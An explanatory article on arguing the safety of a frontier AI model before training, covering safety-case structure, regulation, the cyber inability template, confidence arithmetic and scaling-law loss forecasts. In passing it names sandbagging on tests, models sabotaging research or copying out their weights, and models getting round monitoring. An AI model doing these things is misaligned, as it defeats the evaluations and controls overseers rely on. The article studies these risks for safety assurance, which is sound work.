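# Arguing the safety of a frontier AI model before it has been trained

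## What a safety case is and why one might be asked for before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other industries where failures can kill people write safety cases before major decisions, such as whether to build a plant or license an aircraft. Researchers, governments and AI companies have recently adopted the idea for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Most of their work concerns the release of a finished model. Making the argument before training is harder, because the developer has to show that the model will be safe when nobody can yet test it.

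*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) splits a safety case into four parts. The objective, or claim, is what the developer sets out to show, for instance that the risk of some accident stays below a certain figure. The evidence is whatever bears on the claim, such as test results, calculations and expert judgement. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. The scope, or operating context, is the set of conditions under which that reasoning holds.

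Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. It might claim that the shuttle will injure people no more often than the bus it replaces. It could argue that the shuttle never goes faster than 15 miles an hour, that at this speed it can stop within the distance at which its sensors detect a pedestrian, and that a remote operator takes over if a sensor fails. As evidence, the company would present braking tests on wet and dry roads and logs from supervised trips. The operating context is this one route, in daylight, without snow. If the company moves the shuttle to a motorway, the safety case no longer applies, even though the vehicle is the same.

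The developer bears the burden of proof. According to Buhl and colleagues, a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe, and listing the good practices the developer followed is not enough. Safety cases spread partly in reaction to such lists. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that firms could obey every design rule without ever examining whether the whole system was safe. Usually the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides.

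Safety cases are popular, but it is less certain how well they work. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for the method, though most practitioners think it is effective, and that some critics say it gives false assurance. That criticism is stronger before training, because a reviewer has no trained model to check the argument against.

### What a developer knows before the run, and what it does not

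A frontier model is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, perhaps a trillion of them. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the network predicts each next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average error, called the loss. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, on the order of 10<sup>26</sup> for the largest models. A training run can take months.

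Post-training comes next. The developer trains the model further on examples of the behaviour it wants (fine-tuning), rewards good answers (reinforcement learning), and then stops changing the weights. Release means letting outsiders use the model, either through a service the developer controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

Regulators care about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out autonomous cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range from a harmless chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions to an assistant that can design a new pathogen capable of causing a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture without human help. Loss does not measure where a model falls in this range. A developer who knew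 the final loss to three decimal places would know how well the model predicts text, but would still need a way to infer from that whether it could design a pathogen.

Much else is settled before the run begins. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company could declare at that point:

- when training will start and end, and how much compute it will take
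- what is in the pretraining data, for example whether it includes biological sequences
- where the computers are, who owns them and how the company protects them
- what level of capability the company expects, and how close that comes to any risk threshold
- how it will monitor the run, and which teams will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks

Belfield argues that companies already hold all of this information, so writing it down costs little compared with the training run. Officials can also check the items against one another using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss or another score from model size, data and compute. These laws imply that dates, compute, data and expected capability should stand in some proportion. If a company declares a huge run and a modest model, an official has a reason to ask questions. The developer also has its earlier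 models and years of measurements on them.

Before training, a developer does not have a list of what the new model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues note that overall performance has tended to improve smoothly with more compute and data, but particular abilities have sometimes appeared abruptly, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They wrote in 2023 that no rigorous method existed for reliably determining in advance whether a planned model would have broad and sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In 2025, Belfield still expected surprises despite the best efforts of companies and governments.

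Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a released model, as an illustration rather than a case meant to pass. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope covers the network's size, the training compute and data, who gets access, and how the company watches for misuse. A developer could fill in nearly all of that from a plan. The argument is that the model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm, which is called an inability argument. The evidence would include a survey of possible risks, an expert consultation on where to draw the red lines, test results, a report from outside specialists who have tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much more capable later improvements will make it.

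Two of those items, the test results and the specialists' report, require a trained model. Without them, the case rests mostly on the forecast, which must cover both the model itself and what people will later get it to do. One in ten million per year is a demanding figure even when the finished model is available to test.

### Reasons for not waiting until the model exists

Evidence is thinnest before training, so asking for a safety case then needs a justification. METR, which evaluates AI models, gives several reasons in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025. Testing cars for crash safety and toys for choking hazards before sale is early enough because the danger is mainly to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger other people as soon as it exists.

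Theft is the clearest example of a risk that remains even if a company withdraws a model from the public or forbids its own staff to use it. Somebody may steal the weights for as long as the company holds them, and METR therefore calls training much less reversible than release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMa model to approved researchers, and Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted them on several websites within a week. Because Meta had chosen to share the model, the episode is poor evidence about theft from secure servers, but it is better evidence that a company cannot recall weights once they have spread.

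Use inside the company also carries risks. Employees might misuse a model the public has never heard of. A model working as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself, might pursue goals nobody intended. METR mentions sabotage of research and the copying of weights off company machines, possibly while training is still under way. Anderljung and colleagues add that companies commonly give a model to paid testers and their own staff well before launch. A developer might never release a model, preferring to use it to produce inventions and sell those, and a review tied to release would miss it.

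Another reason to ask for a safety case before training is financial. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring developers to get a regulator's authorisation before training, put the cost of training the most capable models of that time at over a hundred million dollars and projected a billion for a single model by 2027 if trends held. A developer refused permission before the run loses its preparations, but one refused afterwards has a finished product that costs little to run compared with what it cost to make, and may have customers waiting. The training money has already been spent by then, but the developer is still under pressure to earn it back. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* also blames premature releases on rivalry between companies and between states.

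Some other fields also require approval at the development stage. Anderljung and colleagues write that this is less common than approval for sale, but that it exists where the capital spending is large or the object itself is dangerous. In their American examples, builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain highly risky pathogens and toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections.

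These reasons do not all support the same demand. The risks of theft and misuse by staff call for secure servers and close supervision before the run starts, and a regulator could require both without forecasting what the model will do. The forecast matters because precautions are expensive and the right amount depends on how dangerous the model turns out to be. METR accordingly asks companies to forecast the capabilities of future models and to avoid building ones that their safeguards cannot handle. Tests on saved copies during the run might catch a model that misbehaves halfway through training, and they would be better evidence than any prediction. The case for reviewing a run before it starts is therefore strong, but the case that such a review can settle whether the run is safe is much weaker.

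Early requirements also have drawbacks. Anderljung and colleagues would require licences only for the riskiest activities, and they worry that early rules could lock in bad practice, burden safety research and entrench the largest companies. Companies may also regard dates, data and compute as trade secrets. Belfield proposes letting governments see more than the public does.

### How the proposal took shape

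*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear early statement of the idea of forecasting a training run to decide whether to start it. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes wrote the paper. Their first line of defence is to avoid training models that are dangerous enough, and use their abilities unreliably enough, to pose an extreme risk. They define extreme as harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

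The procedure they propose starts with weaker models, some left over from previous runs and others built as experiments on the way to the new one. The developer tests them for dangerous capabilities, looks for unwanted traits that grow with scale, and uses the results to try to forecast the outcome of the planned run. The forecast goes into a training risk assessment. If the results are worrying, the developer can study the cause, change the data or the training method, or train a smaller model than planned. Testing continues at regular intervals during the run. They also advise developers not to promise customers or investors a fixed release date, and to have other work ready for the computers, so that they can tolerate a delay.

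The paper covers outside approval in one sentence: in "mature governance regimes", a potentially risky run could require the consent of an external auditor or a regulator. It does not describe what the auditor would need to see or how accurate a forecast would have to be.

Anderljung and colleagues, writing in the same year, approached the question from the perspective of law. They recommended experiments on small versions of a model before training the full one. The results would determine, for example, how often to test during the run or which security milestones the developer must reach before starting. They also hoped that researchers might discover scaling laws for dangerous capabilities, so that a developer could predict those capabilities from its data, algorithm and compute, much as it already predicted loss. By then, specialists commonly supported some kind of early assessment. In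 a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 94% agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before training, and 98% agreed that they should do so before release.

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models across the life of the system, including "as appropriate, before and during training". The words "as appropriate" leave them a lot of discretion. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases for misuse and for the automation of AI research, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects to the timing. It says a company should argue, before developing a model, that its safeguards suffice, and that waiting until the model has crossed a risk threshold is too late.

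Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments regulate large training runs in stages. Companies would first give notice of these runs. As the risks grew, regulators would ask for a structured case that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, the run might need regulatory approval, as rocket launches and some biological experiments already do.

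### Where things stand in December 2026

Governments have so far concentrated on the release of models rather than their training. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to develop a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models. The head of the National Security Agency uses the results to designate some models as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. They may also ask whether a model still in development will qualify. All of this is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

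Opinions differ on how much that clause matters. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets it as ruling out an "FDA for AI", but points out that a compulsory system would need a government test for dangerous abilities. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have imposed permits anyway without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress.

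The word "voluntary" soon looked doubtful. The same month, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. The Center for American Progress says the government used export controls, which forced both Fable and its sibling Mythos out of public access, and regards the result as de facto licensing. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on 26 June. By then, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. All of these interventions concerned models that already existed.

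The framework remains secret. Officials finished it in August, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models it covers in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that, around the start of November, the administration withheld key documents from the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them and reached an agreement in September. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework includes any questions about developers' training plans.

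American states have relied on disclosure. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute has tested models before release, and the European Union requires developers to notify it of the largest models. None of these arrangements requires developers to get approval before training. Companies that have held back a training run, as Anthropic did with its next model in November 2026, have done so voluntarily.

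## The argument that a planned model will be unable to cause serious harm

A developer can argue for a model's safety in several ways, most of which require a trained model. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted these arguments into four types in *Safety Cases* (2024). An inability argument, the kind that Buhl and colleagues sketch, must show that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. In a control argument, the developer accepts that an unrestricted model might cause a catastrophe and relies on measures such as monitoring or an isolated network to prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe and relies on evidence that it consistently behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer accepts the verdict of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human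 experts.

Clymer and colleagues illustrate the types of argument with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is a baby who cannot walk yet, because he is in jail, because he is committed to obeying the law, or because the head of a security firm vouches for him. They write mainly about decisions to release a model, but they think developers could adapt the framework to decisions about continuing training.

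Trustworthiness is the hardest of the four to argue before the model exists, because the evidence comes from watching the model behave in many situations. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes perhaps the nearest thing to a forecast of it, a method for predicting whether a set of fine-tuning data will make a model less safe. In one test on the open model Qwen3-14B, harmless-looking data raised the measured rate of unsafe behaviour from 40.75% to 44.85%, while the method had predicted 52.10%. The method got the direction right, but its error was larger than the change itself. It also needs an existing model to start from.

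Deference to an AI adviser does not help much either. The adviser could review a training plan today, but it would have the same evidence as the human reviewers, and somebody would first have to show that it is trustworthy. Control is more promising, since a developer can build secure servers and monitoring before the run and pay outsiders to attack them. The developer must still show that the planned model could not get round those measures, and Clymer and colleagues structure that argument the same way as an inability argument. A control argument therefore also needs a forecast of the model's abilities, but only of whether it could get round the measures.

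That leaves inability as the main candidate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects arguments based on safeguards to include some inability claims too, according to its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. Clymer and colleagues rate tests for dangerous capabilities as practical now and potentially strong enough to support a safety case on their own, but rate their scalability as low. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous capability, such as the ability to earn enough money to survive and copy itself on the internet. Inability arguments therefore stop working as models improve, and developers have already had to abandon some.

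### The cyber template, step by step

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a full inability argument for cyberattacks. They chose inability because they considered it the simplest and best understood argument. Their template is for a finished model awaiting release, and they leave the decision whether to train a model for later work.

The top-level claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical limit for frontier AI, and that tying test results to one would suggest more rigour than exists. The same criticism would apply to the one-in-ten-million objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

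The developer then lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker has some technical knowledge but no expertise, and uses the AI model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The danger is that the AI model raises this attacker's skill to that of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer needs to examine only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with the simplest harmful attack is unlikely to help with a harder one.

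The next step is proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the real crime. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Separate sets cover finding flaws and exploiting them. To decide which scores count as dangerous, the developer measures how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search, or asks experts to estimate it.

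Finally, the developer tests the model. It can let the model work alone, let it work with a human overseer, or watch people attempt the tasks with the model's help. A low score is weak evidence if the testers did not try hard, so they must keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further changes barely raise the score. They must also rule out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. The template records such doubts as "defeaters". One is that testers under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model is bad at. Another is that a state with a private collection of software flaws may fine-tune the model better than the testers could. Goemans and colleagues address the second by setting the threshold low enough that the argument would still hold if the model were somewhat more capable than the tests showed.

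All of this covers known kinds of attack. Nobody can list new kinds in advance, so the developer promises to monitor for them after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency.

### The same template without a model

| Step | Finished model | Planned model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | Known attackers, methods and targets | The same, plus attacks that only a stronger model would make practical |
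| Proxy tasks | Exercises with score bands based on human performance | The same exercises, plus harder ones |
| Test results | The model's scores | Forecast scores |
| Elicitation | The best score testers can get | A forecast of the best score anyone will get |
| New kinds of attack | Monitoring after release, with a way to withdraw the model | Monitoring during the run as well, with a way to stop it |

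The first two rows lose little. The human volunteers who set the score bands exist whether or not the model does. Choosing the tasks before anyone knows the scores even removes the temptation to choose ones the model fails. Every test result, however, becomes a forecast, and the forecast rests on five claims:

1. The run will follow the declared training plan.
2. A run on that plan will not bring the loss below a stated figure.
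3. A model with that loss will not exceed a stated level of general ability, such as an average score on broad benchmarks.
4. A model with that general ability will stay below the danger threshold on the proxy tasks, even after the best elicitation anyone manages.
5. A model below that threshold will not cause unacceptable harm.

Each claim sets only an upper limit on the model's capabilities, so a model that turns out weaker than forecast does not undermine the safety case.

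For the first claim, a reviewer could look at hardware records and at the declared dates, compute and data that Belfield describes. Compute alone is not enough, because a forecaster has to track every difference between existing models and the next one, including architecture, data quality and algorithms (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *Declare and Justify*). Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are pessimistic about most kinds of forecasting, but they think tracking these differences may be feasible if developers must report honestly.

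The second claim has the best evidence, because developers can fit scaling laws to small runs. The third is less well supported. A developer can plot the loss of past models against their benchmark scores, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that abrupt changes during training make this kind of extrapolation fail for individual abilities.

For the fourth claim, the developer can compare general benchmarks with dangerous-capability tests across released models, then add an allowance for elicitation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a regression that goes straight from benchmarks to uplift, meaning the extra harm people could do with a model's help:

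U ≈ β<sub>1</sub>B<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>B<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>n</sub>B<sub>n</sub>

Here U is the uplift, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from experiments on older models. The formula is meant to spare developers a months-long human study for every minor new version, so that they can keep such studies for spot checks and worrying forecasts. A developer that has not yet trained its model would have to use forecast scores, so any mistake in the earlier claims would affect the uplift estimate. If the planned model were stronger than every model in the data, the weights might no longer apply.

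The fifth claim depends mostly on attackers and targets, so researchers can study it for years before the training run. The evidence would come from expert analysis, records of real attacks and uplift experiments, but it is still limited. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers in a study do not share a real attacker's motives or constraints, and that a shortage of reliable uplift data makes an inability case less credible.

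### What five links at 95% amount to

Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five claims, and that doubts about one have no bearing on the others. The confidence that all five hold is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

or 77%. This does not mean a 23% chance of disaster. The loss might come in lower than promised, for example, and the model still be hopeless at hacking. It means that in 23% of cases the argument would have failed somewhere, and the developer would need some other reason to believe the model safe.

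Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did similar arithmetic on a fragment of the cyber template. The fragment concerns new kinds of attack and includes a promise to detect one within a day, revise the safety case within five days and take the model offline within one more day. They gave its seven parts made-up confidences of 60% to 90%, which produced an overall confidence of about 17%. Reaching 95% overall would require about 99.3% for each part, which they thought would be extremely hard to achieve. The five-link chain needs about 99% per link to reach 95% overall, and 99.98% per link to reach 99.9%.

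The five claims may not fail independently. If no two of them ever failed together, their 5% doubts would add up to 25%, leaving 75% confidence that all five hold. Barrett and colleagues use this "sum of doubts" as a floor. If the claims always failed together, that confidence would be 95%. Oddly, a common cause of failure therefore raises the total, as long as 95% is the right confidence in each claim.

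The overall confidence usually changes once the reviewer notices an assumption that the claims share. Suppose all five estimates come from older models and rest on the assumption that the developer will train the new one in much the same way, which has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, the reviewer should be 95% confident in each claim, and so about 77% confident in all five (0.95⁵). If it is false, those figures fall to 50% and about 3% (0.5⁵). The overall confidence is then 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 70%, whereas a reviewer who overlooked the assumption would have reported 77%.

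Shared assumptions also spoil attempts to back up one argument with another. Clymer and colleagues give the rule for two arguments, A and B, either of which would be enough:

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A given not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

Two independent arguments that each warrant 77% confidence together give 95% confidence that at least one holds. If the first holds only 30% of the time when the second has failed, the combined confidence is 84%. A second forecast based on the same old models as the first may therefore add much less confidence than it seems to.

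It is unclear how a reviewer would arrive at the 95%. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts, which makes the numbers repeatable, but they still found it hard to quantify confidence. They thought the exercise worthwhile because it shows which doubts matter most. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, list measuring confidence among the unsolved problems and say that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

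### Whether tests can show what a model cannot do

Even a perfect calculation would depend on the tests it is based on. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests set a lower limit on a model's ability but never an upper one. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with a different prompt or different tools. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws, but with better supporting software it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

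Before training, the developer has test results only from older models. A curve fitted to those results predicts what testers would get out of the new model with similar methods, rather than the most it could do. The fourth claim in the chain depends on that maximum, so the developer has to estimate the difference separately.

Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that developers can forecast dangerous capabilities from warning signs. Company safety plans generally assume that a milder "precursor" ability will appear first, leaving time to stop. But the dangerous ability might emerge before the next scheduled test, or the two might appear together because both depend on a third factor. A breakthrough could also change the expected order. A record of accurate forecasts would be reassuring, but a dangerous model may arrive after too few generations for forecasters to establish that record.

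Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse than about models acting on their own. To assess misuse, testers only need to get as much out of a model as an attacker could. If the finished model surprises them, the developer can decline to release it, provided nobody has stolen the weights. A misaligned model acting alone might use abilities that no tester had found, and it could do harm during training or internal use. Autonomous models are therefore the ones that most need a forecast before training, but they are also the ones Barnett and Thiergart think are hardest to forecast.

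Barnett and Thiergart's claim about upper limits goes too far if taken literally. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, an early language model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and hardly anyone would dispute it. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. AISI considers the template a good argument for models with low enough capability, but says that confidence should fall as scores approach the danger threshold. On this basis, a safety case written before training could well pass for a modest model, but would be much harder to defend for the most capable model in the world.

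### A complaint from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, draw on safety science, the study of how to keep hazardous engineered systems safe. Engineers in that field start a safety case with the first design decisions and revise it until they scrap the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out most of this practice. The usual AI safety case is about the moment of release, and it rests on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights without a crash would not be enough by themselves. Feakins and colleagues add that if AI researchers drop the methods, they can no longer cite the success of safety cases in other industries as a reason to use them for AI.

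They criticize the cyber template for resting its claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack directly on evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough. The criticism has merit, because monitoring and an emergency shutdown can limit the damage from a new kind of attack but do not show that the model cannot carry one out.

The critique supports asking for safety arguments before training, because the developer chooses the data and design then. It also counts against a standalone safety case for that stage. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues had suggested a separate "pretraining safety case", but Feakins and colleagues object that this divides stages of development that affect one another. They want the developer to start one case before training and maintain it until the model is retired.

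They would also fill the case with different material. An engineer first tries to remove a hazard, then makes it less likely or less severe, and then records the remaining risk and who has accepted it. In their example, a model's knowledge of weapons comes from its pretraining data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds safety training for those that still get through, and accepts the remaining risk.

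A developer could clean the data before the training run and show a reviewer the result, but would also have to forecast how much this would reduce the finished model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart note that how abilities arise in AI models is poorly understood. Aircraft engineers have much more experience to draw on when they change a part, so the comparison with aviation is less helpful than Feakins and colleagues suggest.

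### Wide margins and stated assumptions

Developers can answer some of these objections by leaving room for error. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing a model on easier versions of a dangerous task. If the model can do only the easiest versions, the difference in difficulty between those and the actual task is the safety margin. A developer can similarly plan a training run small enough that the model's forecast capabilities fall far below the danger threshold. Each claim in the argument can then be less precise, which makes it easier to defend. If that raised confidence in each claim from 95% to 99%, confidence in the whole argument would rise from 77% to 95%.

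The sketch by Buhl and colleagues specifies the margin, which allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for further training with more than 10% of the pretraining compute. Once improvements use up this allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. It is hard to show that the allowance is big enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Google DeepMind for giving too little detail on this, and observes that reasoning models can gain a lot from extra running time alone. Barnett and Thiergart's objection also applies here, because a developer that does not know how fast an ability can rise cannot know how wide the margin should be. A wide margin is also a large sacrifice for a company that aims to build the most capable model it can.

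Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines precursors as smaller components that a model must have before it can reach a more dangerous ability. If a component is necessary, a forecast that the planned model will lack it is good evidence that the model will also lack the dangerous ability, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can yet prove this rigorously. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports experiments on another kind of early warning, signals that appeared a median of 975 training steps before an ability did. In a blind test on ten new runs, the forecast intervals covered all ten. Because these signals appear only during training, they could help someone decide whether to stop a run, but not whether to start it.

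*Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart, proposes requiring developers to publish their assumptions. It lists seven for forecasts, including that the developer has considered every relevant threat, that precursors are necessary and come early enough, and that the forecasts are accurate. Outside experts would review the justification for each assumption, and development of high-risk systems would stop unless the assumptions very probably held. Barnett and Thiergart think several of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, so their rule would probably block most frontier training runs today.

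*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) offers a more flexible version. Assessors would ask which assumptions exclude other explanations of the measurements, but would not need to rule out every such explanation before acting. They would set the standard of evidence according to how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it and what alternatives exist. Training would still face a high standard, because a company cannot recall stolen weights.

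Someone independent of the developer also has to look for assumptions it has missed. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Risk cases may suit decisions made before training better than decisions about release, because neither side would yet have a model to test. The critics could then challenge all five claims on fairly equal terms, provided the developer gave them its records of earlier runs.

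## Evidence from small training runs: forecasting a model's loss

Developers use proxy runs, which are smaller and cheaper than the planned one, to estimate the lower limit on loss that an inability argument needs. They train a series of increasingly large models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it to the planned size. They would do this even if no regulator asked, because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once and must choose its size and the amount of data beforehand.

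### The formula and a worked example

The best-known formula comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another name for weights). The training data ranged from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They described the final losses like this:

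L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

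The researchers used a computer to find the values of the five constants that brought the formula closest to the measured losses, giving little weight to the occasional run that went badly wrong. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Chinchilla, the model they built to test their results, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

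L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/(1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>)<sup>0.28</sup> ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, which comes to 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. With ten times as much compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The loss then falls to 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86.

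A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of e<sup>1.94</sup>, or about 7, which means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely ones. Ten times the compute lowers the perplexity to about 6.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, treats perplexity as equivalent to loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size. As they had predicted, Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, which supported their advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. This comparison is a looser test than checking a model's loss against a value predicted in advance.

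### The GPT-4 forecast and what followed

The most famous forecast of that stricter kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It uses a simpler formula, L = aC<sup>b</sup> + c, in which C is training compute, c is the floor and b is negative. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The smallest used about one ten-billionth, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published scaling laws. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the run started but used no results from the run, so it could have made the same forecast beforehand. According to OpenAI's report, the formula predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", and a similar method worked for most of a set of coding problems.

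The result is impressive, but a reviewer could do little with it. The report plots the forecast without giving its error, and a moderate error would look small on a chart that covers ten orders of magnitude. OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, data and compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. It also designed its training software to behave predictably as models grew, and another developer's software might not. The result comes from a single run, published by a company with little reason to publicise a failed forecast.

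There is little public evidence about later frontier runs. Anthropic's chief science officer states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the losses of successive models, but these figures do not show whether the losses were forecast in advance. OpenAI's figures do show the danger of extrapolating by date. Its loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, as Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. A scaling law given the right compute and training recipe might have predicted the change, but outsiders do not have the figures to check.

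### How far the curve can be extended

Academic tests do report errors, though for much smaller models. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the Hoffmann formula to small runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions were good up to about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, but got worse quickly at 100 times and beyond. Li and Maddison saw the same pattern in the original Hoffmann data. When the gap reached about 1,000 times, the error on the larger runs was 11 times the error on the runs used for fitting. A close fit to small runs is therefore weak evidence that the formula will predict the loss of a much larger run.

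When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the best results from their runs, the lines had different slopes, a warning sign that the trend bends. They noted the bend but left it for later work.

Li and Maddison propose a replacement based on a simplified picture of training, in which the weights move step by step towards a target while random noise pushes them off course. Their formula keeps the three parts of the Hoffmann formula and adds a fourth for the noise from basing each step on a small batch of text. Its error was about as low on the larger runs as on the smaller ones, even at 1,000 times the compute. But the biggest model had only 2 billion parameters, and the biggest run used 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, less than a millionth of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP frontier run.

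These results are compatible with OpenAI's success at 10,000 times the compute, because Li and Maddison attempted a harder task. They were predicting loss for many combinations of model size and data, including poor ones, while OpenAI needed only one point on a curve for one carefully tuned recipe.

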